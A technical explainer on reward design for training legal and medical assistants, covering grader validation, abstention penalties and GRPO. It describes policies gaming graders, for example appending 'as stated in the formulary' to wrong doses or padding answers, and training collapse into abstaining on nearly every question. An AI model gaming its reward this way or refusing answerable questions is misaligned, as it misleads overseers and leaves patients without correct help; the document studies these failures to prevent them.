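A rubric often gives several answers the same score, so GRPO learns nothing from them even if a lawyer could rank them easily. Cai and colleagues therefore used their legal rubrics to train reward models, which give finer scores.

Five language models answered each question, and their answers were scored against the rubric for one dimension (Style, Element or Chain). Cai and colleagues then built three kinds of preference pair: the top answer with the next one below it, a good answer with a middling one, and a middling answer with a much worse one. The reward model learns fine distinctions from the first kind and broad ones from the other two. They discarded questions on which all five answers tied. The Element model needed only 2,244 pairs, and no human had to compare the answers in them.

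They trained one model for each of the three dimensions, starting each from Qwen3-8B and using the Bradley–Terry loss. They then merged the three models by adding each one's weight changes to the starting model's weights. The changes barely overlapped, which gave some reason to hope that they wouldn't interfere with each other.

The table shows how well each grader selected answers. Style is the percentage of cases in which the grader preferred a real court text to a model's imitation. Element and Chain are the benchmark scores of the answers the grader picked from five candidates. Skywork is a family of general-purpose reward models, with versions built on Qwen and on Llama.

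| Grader | Style | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice or average candidate | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rubric | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Legal reward model for that dimension | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Merged legal reward model | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen version | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| Skywork, Llama version | 52.5 | 57.6 | 49.8 |

The legal reward models outperformed the rubrics used to produce their training data. Merging the models lowered performance only slightly on Element but by 12 points on Style, so a team that wants separate scores should probably keep separate models.

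The Qwen version of Skywork beat the legal model on Element and came within 0.3 points of it on Chain. It had no training on these legal rubrics but had learned from far more preference data. A team with a few thousand domain comparisons should therefore test an existing reward model before training its own. The team could also fine-tune the general model on domain preferences, as Cheng, Xie and colleagues proposed in *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (2023). They found that training first on a broad mix of general preferences helped the model keep its general judgement, though they used ChatGPT to simulate the domain experts.

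Cai and colleagues also used the legal reward models for GRPO. On Element, this raised the policy's average score from 60.6 after supervised fine-tuning to 66.7, and its accuracy on financial calculations from 81.8% to 89.8%. A reward that only checked the final answer raised the average to just 60.9 and lowered accuracy on financial calculations to 75.8%. The reward model's gain on Chain was much smaller, from 56.0 to 56.4. Cai and colleagues didn't report training a policy with Skywork, so its lead in picking Element answers may not carry over to training.

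### Separate graders for honesty, helpfulness and compliance

The Chinese company Alibaba trained its medical model, QuarkMed, in two stages of reinforcement learning, using several kinds of grader (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*). The first stage covers tasks with known answers, such as diagnosis and choosing a medicine. A program checks the answer against fixed rules, including standard disease codes, and a language model handles synonyms and incomplete labels. Adding the language model improved diagnosis by 3 percentage points over rules alone.

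The second stage trains general behaviour and uses separate graders:

- Honesty. A reward model scores medical accuracy.
- Helpfulness. A reward model learns from annotators' preferences on tens of thousands of users' questions.
- Compliance. A language model applies written rules about style and format, which developers can change without retraining it.

A further reward model checks that the final summary agrees with the reasoning before it.

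Experts need a lot of time to find factual errors, so Li and colleagues built the honesty grader iteratively. They first trained a language model on expert-checked examples to reason about an answer and then score it. This model scored several answers per question and turned them into preference pairs. Li and colleagues filtered the pairs, added manually labelled ones and trained the reward model on both. The reward model then scored new answers, and human annotators relabelled those with wrong or ambiguous scores for the next round. This focuses the experts' time on the cases where the grader is least reliable.

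The helpfulness grader has a similar loop to counter reward hacking, such as padding answers. Li and colleagues sent new answers from the training run back to annotators and updated the grader. Without examples of the policy's new behaviors, the grader can't be trained to penalize them.

With these rewards, GRPO scored 3.84 out of 5 overall and DPO scored 3.49. GRPO also scored higher on honesty (2.40 out of 3, against 2.16) but lower on comprehensiveness. Because both methods used the same rewards, the comparison supports the choice of algorithm but doesn't measure the benefit of separate graders.

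### Checking the grader before training

Published agreement figures offer limited reassurance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that language models agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 healthcare studies, with a median of 83%. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, agreement was 95.4% on 3,864 rubric items for the questions about patient records, but all the answers came from one model.

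Overall agreement is also a poor measure when most answers meet most criteria. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared candidate graders with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench marks. The physicians marked 77% as met, so a grader that passed everything would agree with them 77% of the time. A more useful measure is how often the grader marks a criterion "not met" when the physicians do.

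Suppose pharmacists mark 200 of the medicines assistant's answers on whether they give the formulary's dose.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists say the dose is right | 156 | 4 | 160 |
| Pharmacists say the dose is wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The grader agrees with the pharmacists on 180 of the 200 answers, or 90%. Its false-fail rate is only 4 out of 160, or 2.5%, but its false-pass rate is 16 out of 40, or 40%, which is too high for training a medicines assistant.

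Good performance on one criterion doesn't guarantee it on another either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five language models with clinicians in which even the best model reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and recommends checking each criterion separately. The developers of the medicines assistant use this procedure:

1. Collect answers from the policy before training. Add deliberately wrong ones, such as correct answers with a changed dose or a missing warning.
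2. Have two pharmacists mark every criterion without seeing the grader's marks, and settle disagreements with a third.
3. Set the highest acceptable false-pass and false-fail rates for each criterion before running the grader, with the strictest limits on false passes for doses and emergencies.
4. Run the grader and count the two kinds of error separately for each criterion.
5. Read every false pass and look for a pattern. Rewrite the criterion or the grader's instructions, then test the new version on fresh answers.
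6. Repeat the check on answers from later in training, because the policy's style will have changed.

The deliberately wrong answers are necessary because the false-pass rate is measured only on wrong answers, and a competent policy may write few of them. If a grader passes none of 40 wrong doses, its true false-pass rate could still be about 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the grader must reject every one of about 300 wrong doses. Gunjal and colleagues tested their graders similarly, by asking a language model to make 3,027 good HealthBench answers subtly worse.

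A panel of language models doesn't replace this check. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models from different companies marked 50 answers that clinicians had also marked. Each model made 10 to 16 false passes but only 1 to 4 false fails. Part of this gap may come from a strict clinician, since the study's two clinicians differed in strictness. Requiring all four models to pass an answer roughly halved the false passes compared with accepting a two-to-two tie, but didn't eliminate them.

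### Why false passes on dosages matter more

Suppose grader A fails 10% of right doses and passes no wrong ones, while grader B passes 10% of wrong doses and fails no right ones. If these errors are random, the two graders are equally good for training on average. With A, a right dose earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0. With B, they earn 1 and 0.1. The gap is 0.9 both times, and in general it equals

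1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

which Gupta and Joshi give as the factor that scales the learning signal.

But graders' errors usually follow patterns that a policy can learn. Suppose grader A rejects correct doses when they are given in spoonfuls, and grader B accepts any dose followed by "as stated in the formulary". The policy initially answers 20% of a set of difficult questions about children's doses correctly.

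| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the start | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| What the policy can learn from the error | To give doses in millilitres | To add "as stated in the formulary" |
| Average reward once it has learned this | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Doses that are still wrong | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong doses that earn full reward | None | All |

With A, the policy stops using a phrasing that some parents would find clearer, but it can only raise its reward further by getting more doses right. With B, every answer now earns 1, so training no longer favours the right dose. The false-pass rate has risen from 10% to 100%, yet the developers' charts show a perfect score. B's errors are also worse for patients because they leave children with wrong doses, while A's waste some good answers during training.

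Experiments support the distinction between random and learnable errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the reward on programming tasks. The best score was 0.900 with 30% false fails and 5% false passes, and 0.905 with 5% false fails and 30% false passes, so neither kind was clearly worse. The best score fell to 0.781 only when both rates reached 50%. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the grader passed any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

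The initial false-pass rate doesn't predict this damage well. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared a grader that accepted wrong numbers both above and below the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader passed fewer wrong answers at first but trained worse policies, because its errors all pushed in the same direction. A dose checker that tolerates slight overdoses but not slight underdoses would have the same fault, so the developers read the false passes as well as counting them.

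### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from Google's T5 family with reward models of varying accuracy. The reward models scored answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted and gave rewards less suited to the task.

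This result is now mostly of historical interest. The most accurate reward model for factuality was right only 77% of the time, and the figures for relevance and completeness were about 70%. Other reward models, no more accurate than these, judged the final policies. The lesson is that accuracy on a fixed test set is an incomplete guide to how a grader will perform in training, not that a medicines assistant needs a less accurate dose checker. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found the same problem with RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models. Among the best models, higher scores went with worse policies after training.

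*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. In most of its six areas, a model has to pick the one good answer out of four, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The top model picked the on-topic answer 98.4% of the time but the factually accurate one only 84.6%. A general reward model may therefore be good enough to catch off-topic answers, but factual claims about medicines need a grader with access to the formulary.

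RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with how well a reward model picked the best of several answers, but they were less reliable for choosing a reward model for PPO. Malik and colleagues found that the policy could turn out much worse if it and the reward model came from different model families, even with a high-scoring reward model.

A high general score doesn't guarantee good judgement in a particular domain either. The Llama version of Skywork had the top score on RewardBench 2, 84.1%, while the Qwen version scored 78.4%. On the Chinese legal tests in LexReward, the Qwen version did better, and the Llama version did little better than chance on Style. The language of the tests may explain much of this. The developers of the medicines assistant therefore use public benchmarks only to draw up a shortlist. They run each candidate through the pharmacists' check and do a short pilot training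 run with each of the best two. Pharmacists then mark the resulting answers without knowing which grader was used in training.

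## Setting the penalty for a false answer

Even if the grader recognises every false answer, the developers still have to decide how much reward to deduct for one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scoring encourages models to make things up. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer, while a guess might earn the point. Students face the same incentive in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

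Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for one team member's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Pretraining makes some such errors almost unavoidable. The team's analysis predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model will invent at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing, because a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and an admission of ignorance has none.

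In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposed scoring a right answer +1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and an error below 0. The size of that negative score, the *error penalty*, determines how sure the policy should be before it answers.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a false answer earns −λ. If the policy's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected reward is

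q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is above 0, the reward for abstaining, when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

The table applies this rule to 1,000 invented questions for the medicines assistant. The policy has a 95% chance of being right on each of 600 questions, 80% on each of 200, 60% on each of 100 and 30% on each of the last 100.

| λ | Answers only if more than | Right | False | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
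| 0 | 0% sure | 820 | 180 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 790 | 110 | 100 |
| 3 | 75% sure | 730 | 70 | 200 |
| 9 | 90% sure | 570 | 30 | 400 |

Each increase in λ removes fewer false answers per right answer lost than the last. Raising λ from 0 to 1 avoids 70 false answers and loses 30 right ones. Raising it from 3 to 9 avoids 40 false answers and loses 160 right ones, which makes sense only if a false answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good.

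Some developers give abstention a reward of its own, a. The policy should then answer when q > (λ + a) / (1 + λ). This adds no real flexibility, because subtracting a from all three rewards and rescaling them gives an ordinary three-way reward with a penalty of

(λ + a) / (1 − a)

A penalty of 1 with an abstention reward of 0.5 sets the same 75% threshold as a penalty of 3 with no abstention reward. Converting between such reward schemes is useful mainly for comparing experiments that set their rewards differently.

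### Working out λ from the cost of an error

In principle, λ is the harm of a false answer divided by the benefit of a right one, both compared with abstaining. If the medicines assistant abstains, the patient has to phone a pharmacy. A right answer saves her the call, and a false one may lead her to take the wrong dose.

Pharmacists would struggle to put a number on that ratio. It is easier to ask them how sure the assistant should be before it answers instead of referring the patient to them. If they say p, then λ = p / (1 − p). The pharmacists in the example want 75% certainty for whether to take a tablet with food, which gives λ = 3, and 99% for a child's dose, which gives λ = 99.

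The penalty can also depend on the type of error. Suppose the penalty is 9 for giving too short an interval between doses and 1 for giving one that is too long. If the policy's mistakes are evenly split between the two, the average penalty is 5, and the policy should answer when it assigns its answer a probability above 83% of being correct.

A high penalty requires a very reliable grader. If the grader wrongly fails 10% of right answers, an answer that is certain to be right passes only 90% of the time. With λ at 9, its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so no answer has a positive expected reward. In general, with a false-fail rate f, λ has to stay below (1 − f) / f. The dose grader described earlier had a false-fail rate of 2.5%, so the limit is 39, and a penalty of 99 would train the policy never to give a dose. The developers therefore train with λ at 9 for doses and have a program compare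 every dose with the formulary before the patient sees it. False passes are still the more dangerous error for the reasons given earlier, but false fails do more harm to training when λ is high.

### The three-way reward in practice

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, tested this reward most directly in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages. The binary reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-way reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, so λ was 1.

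| Training | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. The three-way reward produced 3.7 points fewer right answers than the binary reward, but also 20.1 points fewer false ones. That trade is worthwhile if a false answer does more than about 0.18 (3.7 / 20.1) times as much harm as a right answer does good. This is probably true of any medical or legal question.

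By the same figures, this model is far from safe for patients. When it answered, it was right 74.5% of the time, so an assistant that always abstained would score higher if the penalty for a false answer were more than about 2.9 times the reward for a right one. The model dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, and a stronger one would give more right answers. It is still worth comparing any model with an assistant that always abstains.

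The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method got right and answered the other 15.5% falsely, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them. On questions that name two options and ask which is larger, the three-way reward cut false answers from 39.8% before training to 16.5%. A patient's question about which of two hay fever tablets will suit her better has the same form, and a guess at either tablet would sound plausible.

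Wei and colleagues also tested the models without the web pages. With the three-way reward, right answers fell to 38.7%, but false answers didn't rise (16.3%), because the model abstained on 45.0% of the questions. With the binary reward, false answers rose to 57.2%. The three-way reward's result is encouraging for an assistant that will sometimes fail to find the relevant formulary entry.

They then varied the reward for abstention and concluded that 0 was best. Their main score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones, so each false answer cancelled one right answer. The last column below shows the score recalculated so that each false answer cancels three.

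| Abstention reward | Equivalent λ | Right | False | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

When errors are treated as more harmful, the abstention reward of 0.5 does best. The best value depends on how much harm an error does, so a team that uses the neutral setting also accepts its assumption about that harm.

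With DPO, using "I don't know" as the preferred answer to questions the model couldn't answer, the rate of false answers on CRAG was still 43.7%. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the rate to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose again in the fourth. In a separate comparison, replacing the language-model grader with a simple rule-based one led the policy to abstain on about 96% of questions and answer almost none correctly. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the grader's signal. A rule that rejects right answers in unexpected wording would have that effect, for the reason given above.

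### When the policy stops answering

Even a small reward for abstention can lead a model to abstain on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Right answers earned 1, false ones 0 and abstentions 0.05. Under the threshold rule, the model should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%, but it abstained on 99.9% of questions when they trained it without first showing it examples of successful searches. With no reward for abstention, the same model learned to answer 49.3% of questions correctly.

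In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced a similar collapse to the groups of answers that GRPO compares. Early in training, many groups contain only false answers and abstentions. In a group of three false answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone right answer would, however slightly its reward exceeds that of the false answers. Groups in which a right answer scores higher than an abstention are less common at this stage, so the policy mostly learns to abstain. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and the reward can't lead the policy to answer again. In Gao and colleagues' runs with 64 questions per batch, the abstention rate soon reached 100%.

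A model can also abstain too rarely. GRPO can only reinforce abstentions that the policy generates, so the reward alone won't teach a model to say "I don't know" if it never does so during training.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, produced both extremes on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to the four options, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining.

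| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / false / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / false / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row is what the rule predicts, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and abstaining is therefore never the better choice. Further down, a reward of 0.3 made the larger model usefully cautious but stopped the smaller one from answering. The smaller model was right less than half the time and probably couldn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but a jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance. A penalty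 that works for one model therefore needs to be retested on another.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the smaller model never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first fine-tuning it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5, it then gave false answers to 26% of the problems, compared with 54% for the original model, but correct answers fell from 46% to 35%. Random replacement also teaches the model to abstain on questions it can answer, so the medicines assistant's examples of abstention should come from questions the formulary doesn't settle.

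#### Changing the reward to match the group

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to let the reward depend on whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn +1, and false answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn +1 and false answers −1. Training has two stages:

1. Half of the questions use this reward. The other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group of false answers and abstentions has no effect on the policy. This gives the policy time to learn right answers before it learns to abstain.
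2. All questions use the group-dependent reward, which turns many of the remaining false answers into abstentions.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions from the Natural Questions dataset and also tested it on BioASQ, a biomedical set it hadn't trained on.

| Training | Natural Questions: right / false / abstained | BioASQ: right / false / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 |
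| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |

Both stages mattered. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the policy stopped abstaining entirely, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention. Using the group-dependent reward from the start reduced the share of correct answers on Natural Questions to 36.0%.

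Training with KARL produced many more right answers than training with the fixed reward, but also more false ones. On BioASQ, right answers rose by 18.7 points and false ones by 5.5, so KARL is the better choice only if one false answer counts for less than about 3.4 right ones. For a medicines assistant with λ at 9, the more cautious fixed-reward model would be better.

The group-dependent reward also has no λ to adjust. If the policy is right one time in five and writes eight answers to a question, there is an 83% chance that at least one will be right. The reward then treats the question as one the policy can answer and penalises an abstention as heavily as a false answer. That might be reasonable for trivia, but not for questions about doses. The developers of the medicines assistant could borrow the two stages and use their own λ in the second.

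The collapse may also be less of a risk for an assistant with a good source. The fixed three-way reward increased correct answers in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where the model had web pages to read, but correct answers fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the model had to rely on memory. A policy given the right formulary entry will produce more correct answers early in training, so fewer groups should contain only false answers and abstentions.

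#### Changing the reward to match the question

Zhang and colleagues set the abstention reward separately for each question. They first measured how often an ordinary version of the model, trained without abstention, got the question right. Calling that success rate p, they set the abstention reward at

1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstention less attractive. With γ at 0.2, a question that the model gets right half the time has an abstention reward of 0.13, well below the 0.5 it can expect from answering. For a question it gets right one time in 20, the abstention reward is 0.45 and abstaining pays better. The two are equal at a success rate of about 25%, equivalent to a λ of only about 0.3.

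They also adjusted the abstention reward during training. It falls when the policy abstains more often across a batch than expected from the success rates, and rises when the policy abstains less often. This prevents the runaway abstention that the fixed reward caused.

The table compares results after an initial round of training on 5,000 examples of successful searches. Each result is an average across three sets of questions that require combining several facts.

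| Abstention reward | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adapted to each question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The adaptive reward matched the fixed reward's rate of false answers, and its rate of correct answers was 4 points higher. The adaptive reward requires an extra round of inference to measure the success rates, and γ still needs tuning.

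A more basic objection for a medicines assistant is that the abstention reward depends on how difficult the question is for the model, not on how much harm an error would do. Abstaining on a hard question about the colour of a tablet would earn the same reward as abstaining on an equally hard one about a child's dose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may also abstain more on subjects its pretraining covered poorly, including minority cultures. Patients with rare diseases could also get more abstentions for this reason. The adaptive reward is probably best used to keep training stable, with the penalty still based on harm.

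Zhang and colleagues also mixed unanswerable questions into training without rewarding abstention. When these made up 30% of the questions, the model abstained on 52.2% of the test questions if it started from scratch, but on 1.8% if it had first seen the search examples. The medicines assistant's training set includes 2,000 unanswerable questions, and this result suggests that the share of such questions alone won't determine how often the policy abstains.

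### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

The developers want a λ of 3 for questions about food and 9 for questions about doses. Standard GRPO may train the policy as if the two penalties were the same. He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that this happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take a group of eight answers, six right and two false.

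| | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Right answer, reward minus mean | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| False answer, reward minus mean | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 4.33 |
| Advantage of a right answer | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Advantage of a false answer | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The larger penalty makes the differences five times as large, but it does the same to the standard deviation. If a share s of the answers is right, the distances from the mean are (1 + λ)(1 − s) for a right answer and −(1 + λ)s for a false one, and the standard deviation is (1 + λ)√(s(1 − s)). The factor (1 + λ) cancels, which leaves

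advantage of a right answer = √((1 − s) / s)
advantage of a false answer = −√(s / (1 − s))

λ also cancels out in a group of false answers and abstentions, and it is not used in a group of right answers and abstentions. The penalty therefore affects the advantages only when a group contains all three outcomes. With four right answers, two abstentions and two false answers, an abstention has an advantage of −0.30 if λ is 1 and +0.42 if λ is 9, so the size of the penalty determines whether the policy becomes more or less likely to abstain. He et al. found that such groups were rare in their runs and became rarer during training.

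The size of a reward can still matter in GRPO. Wei and colleagues divided by the standard deviation and still saw abstention rise when they rewarded it more, presumably because of the groups with all three outcomes. But they used one setting throughout each run, while He and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the penalty varies from question to question. The medicines assistant is an example of the harder case because it has separate penalties for food and doses.

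#### Keeping the penalty in the advantage

In their experiments, the prompt tells the model how sure it has to be, and λ is set to match. A target of 0.9, for instance, comes with a penalty of 9. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, did this with standard GRPO, and the model behaved almost identically whatever the target. He and colleagues reproduced that failure and made three changes, which they call RLEC:

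- They subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the example above, a false answer then has an advantage of −1.5 or −7.5, depending on λ.
- They multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)^b, where p is the target. Without this, questions with high targets would dominate training, since a target of 0.99 implies a penalty of 99. With b at 1 and a target of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.1 and a false one −0.9. The threshold stays at 90% because both rewards shrink by the same factor.
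- They raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The policy sees strong differences between targets at first and smaller, more stable updates later.

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 questions, half mathematics problems and half questions about supplied passages, some with the necessary passages removed. The targets ranged from 0 to 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. When the target was 0 and the model had to answer everything, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward, so learning to abstain caused little loss of knowledge.

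Further experiments support this explanation. Putting the division back made the model ignore the target again, and doubling the group size to 16 for the earlier method didn't help. With b fixed at 0, the model learned early to tell the targets apart, but its abstention rate swung sharply, and with b fixed at 1, it hardly learned to tell them apart. Removing the division from ordinary right-or-wrong training made no clear difference to accuracy.

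The model still falls short of the accuracy target in the prompt. At a target of 90%, the smaller model's answers were right about 81% of the time. The shortfall was largest on questions that depend on memorised facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, it averaged 38 percentage points, barely better than the 39 points after right-or-wrong training. On questions about supplied passages, it averaged only 1 point. The medicines assistant's work is more like answering questions about passages than recalling facts, provided it finds the right formulary entry. He and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences could be noise.

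The developers of the medicines assistant can use the same method with an accuracy target for each class of question, then measure whether the accuracy of each class matches its target. The reward assumes that each answer is right, false or an abstention, but a long answer can mix true and false claims.

### Training the model to state its confidence

An alternative is to have the model answer every question and say how likely it is to be right. A program then shows the answer to the patient only if the stated confidence is high enough. He and colleagues compared their method with one of this kind, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues developed. Its reward is

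y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a false one, and c is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, an old measure of the accuracy of forecasts.

| | States 0.9 | States 0.5 | States 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if right | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Reward if false | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Average if the answer is right 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
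| Average if the answer is right 20% of the time | −0.45 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

In both the last two rows, the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. It also earns more when its answer is more likely to be right, so the reward doesn't encourage it to give a false answer and report no confidence in it.

The RLCR reward is closely related to the three-way reward. Suppose the program shows an answer only when c is at least p, and scores it 1 − p if right and −p if false. He and colleagues prove that the average of this score over p from 0 to 1 is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains for all possible error penalties at once, and developers can choose one after training.

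If pharmacists decide after a month that a medicines assistant's threshold for children's doses is too low, the developers can raise it without retraining. They can also give the RLEC model a new target in its prompt, but a model trained with a single fixed λ would need another training run.

Wei and colleagues object that a model with perfectly accurate confidence will still give false answers if it always answers. A program can largely solve this problem by withholding the low-confidence answers. If the patient instead sees every answer with a percentage beside it, the objection holds, and she may not know what to do with "70% confident" when she asks how much medicine to give a baby.

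In He and colleagues' tests, neither RLEC nor RLCR was clearly better overall. RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy with both the larger and the smaller model. On a score for combining right answers with few errors, RLEC did better with the larger model and RLCR did better with the smaller one. When the two methods answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar.

RLCR and RLEC differed more in how finely the developers could control them. The RLCR model output confidence scores only in steps of 0.1, though the prompt allowed more decimal places. Thresholds of 0.91 and 0.99 would therefore let through the same answers, those with a score of 1.0. RLEC responded to targets 0.01 apart on competition mathematics problems, including targets above any it had trained on, up to 0.95. But the pharmacists want 99% for children's doses, and neither method has been shown to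 distinguish that from 95%.

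## Checking facts in long answers

Suppose a patient asks the medicines assistant how to take alendronic acid, a weekly tablet for weak bones. A useful answer tells her to take it on an empty stomach with plain water and to stay upright for half an hour afterwards. It also explains what to do about a missed tablet and when to stop taking the drug and call a doctor. The answer might contain ten separate facts. If nine are right and one is wrong, such as the storage advice, the answer doesn't fit any of the outcomes in a three-way reward.

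If the developers mark any answer with an error as false, every extra fact adds risk. If each fact has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a two-fact answer has a 90% chance of being free of errors, a ten-fact answer 60% and a 30-fact answer 21%. The policy could raise its reward just by leaving facts out. A single verdict also treats an answer with one error the same as an answer with ten.

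The usual alternative is to grade each *atomic claim*, a single factual statement taken from the answer so that a grader can check it alone. It takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. "Take it with water and stay upright for 30 minutes" becomes two claims, and both have to name the medicine, because "stay upright for 30 minutes" means nothing by itself.
2. Look for evidence about each claim, in the formulary or on the web.
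3. Label each claim *supported*, *refuted* or *uncertain*. Uncertain means that the evidence doesn't settle it.
4. Turn the labels into a reward.

### How Baichuan-M3 checks claims

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Baichuan used this method to train a 235-billion-parameter medical model. One grader scores each answer against a rubric, and a separate fact checker examines its claims. The team added the fact checker because rubrics had made false claims more likely. Once the previous model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details that could earn the remaining points, and these were more likely to be wrong.

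GPT-5 could split answers into claims but was too slow to use during training, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. This raised the share of GPT-5's claims that the small model found from 30% to 73%. A 32-billion-parameter version did no better. The fact checker therefore never receives about a quarter of the claims that GPT-5 would have extracted, and the policy is not penalized if any of them are false.

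A language model with a search tool then checks each claim against medical sources such as clinical guidelines, searching until it has enough evidence to label the claim. This takes a lot of computation. The small model extracted about 47 claims per answer, so 16 answers to a question would require around 750 checks.

Dou and colleagues cut external searches by about 85% with a two-level cache of earlier verdicts. The system first looks for a claim with exactly the same wording. If there is none, it compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and reuses the verdict on a sufficiently similar claim. Answers to the same question tend to make the same claims in different words, so the share of claims found in the cache rose from under 40% early in training to about 80%.

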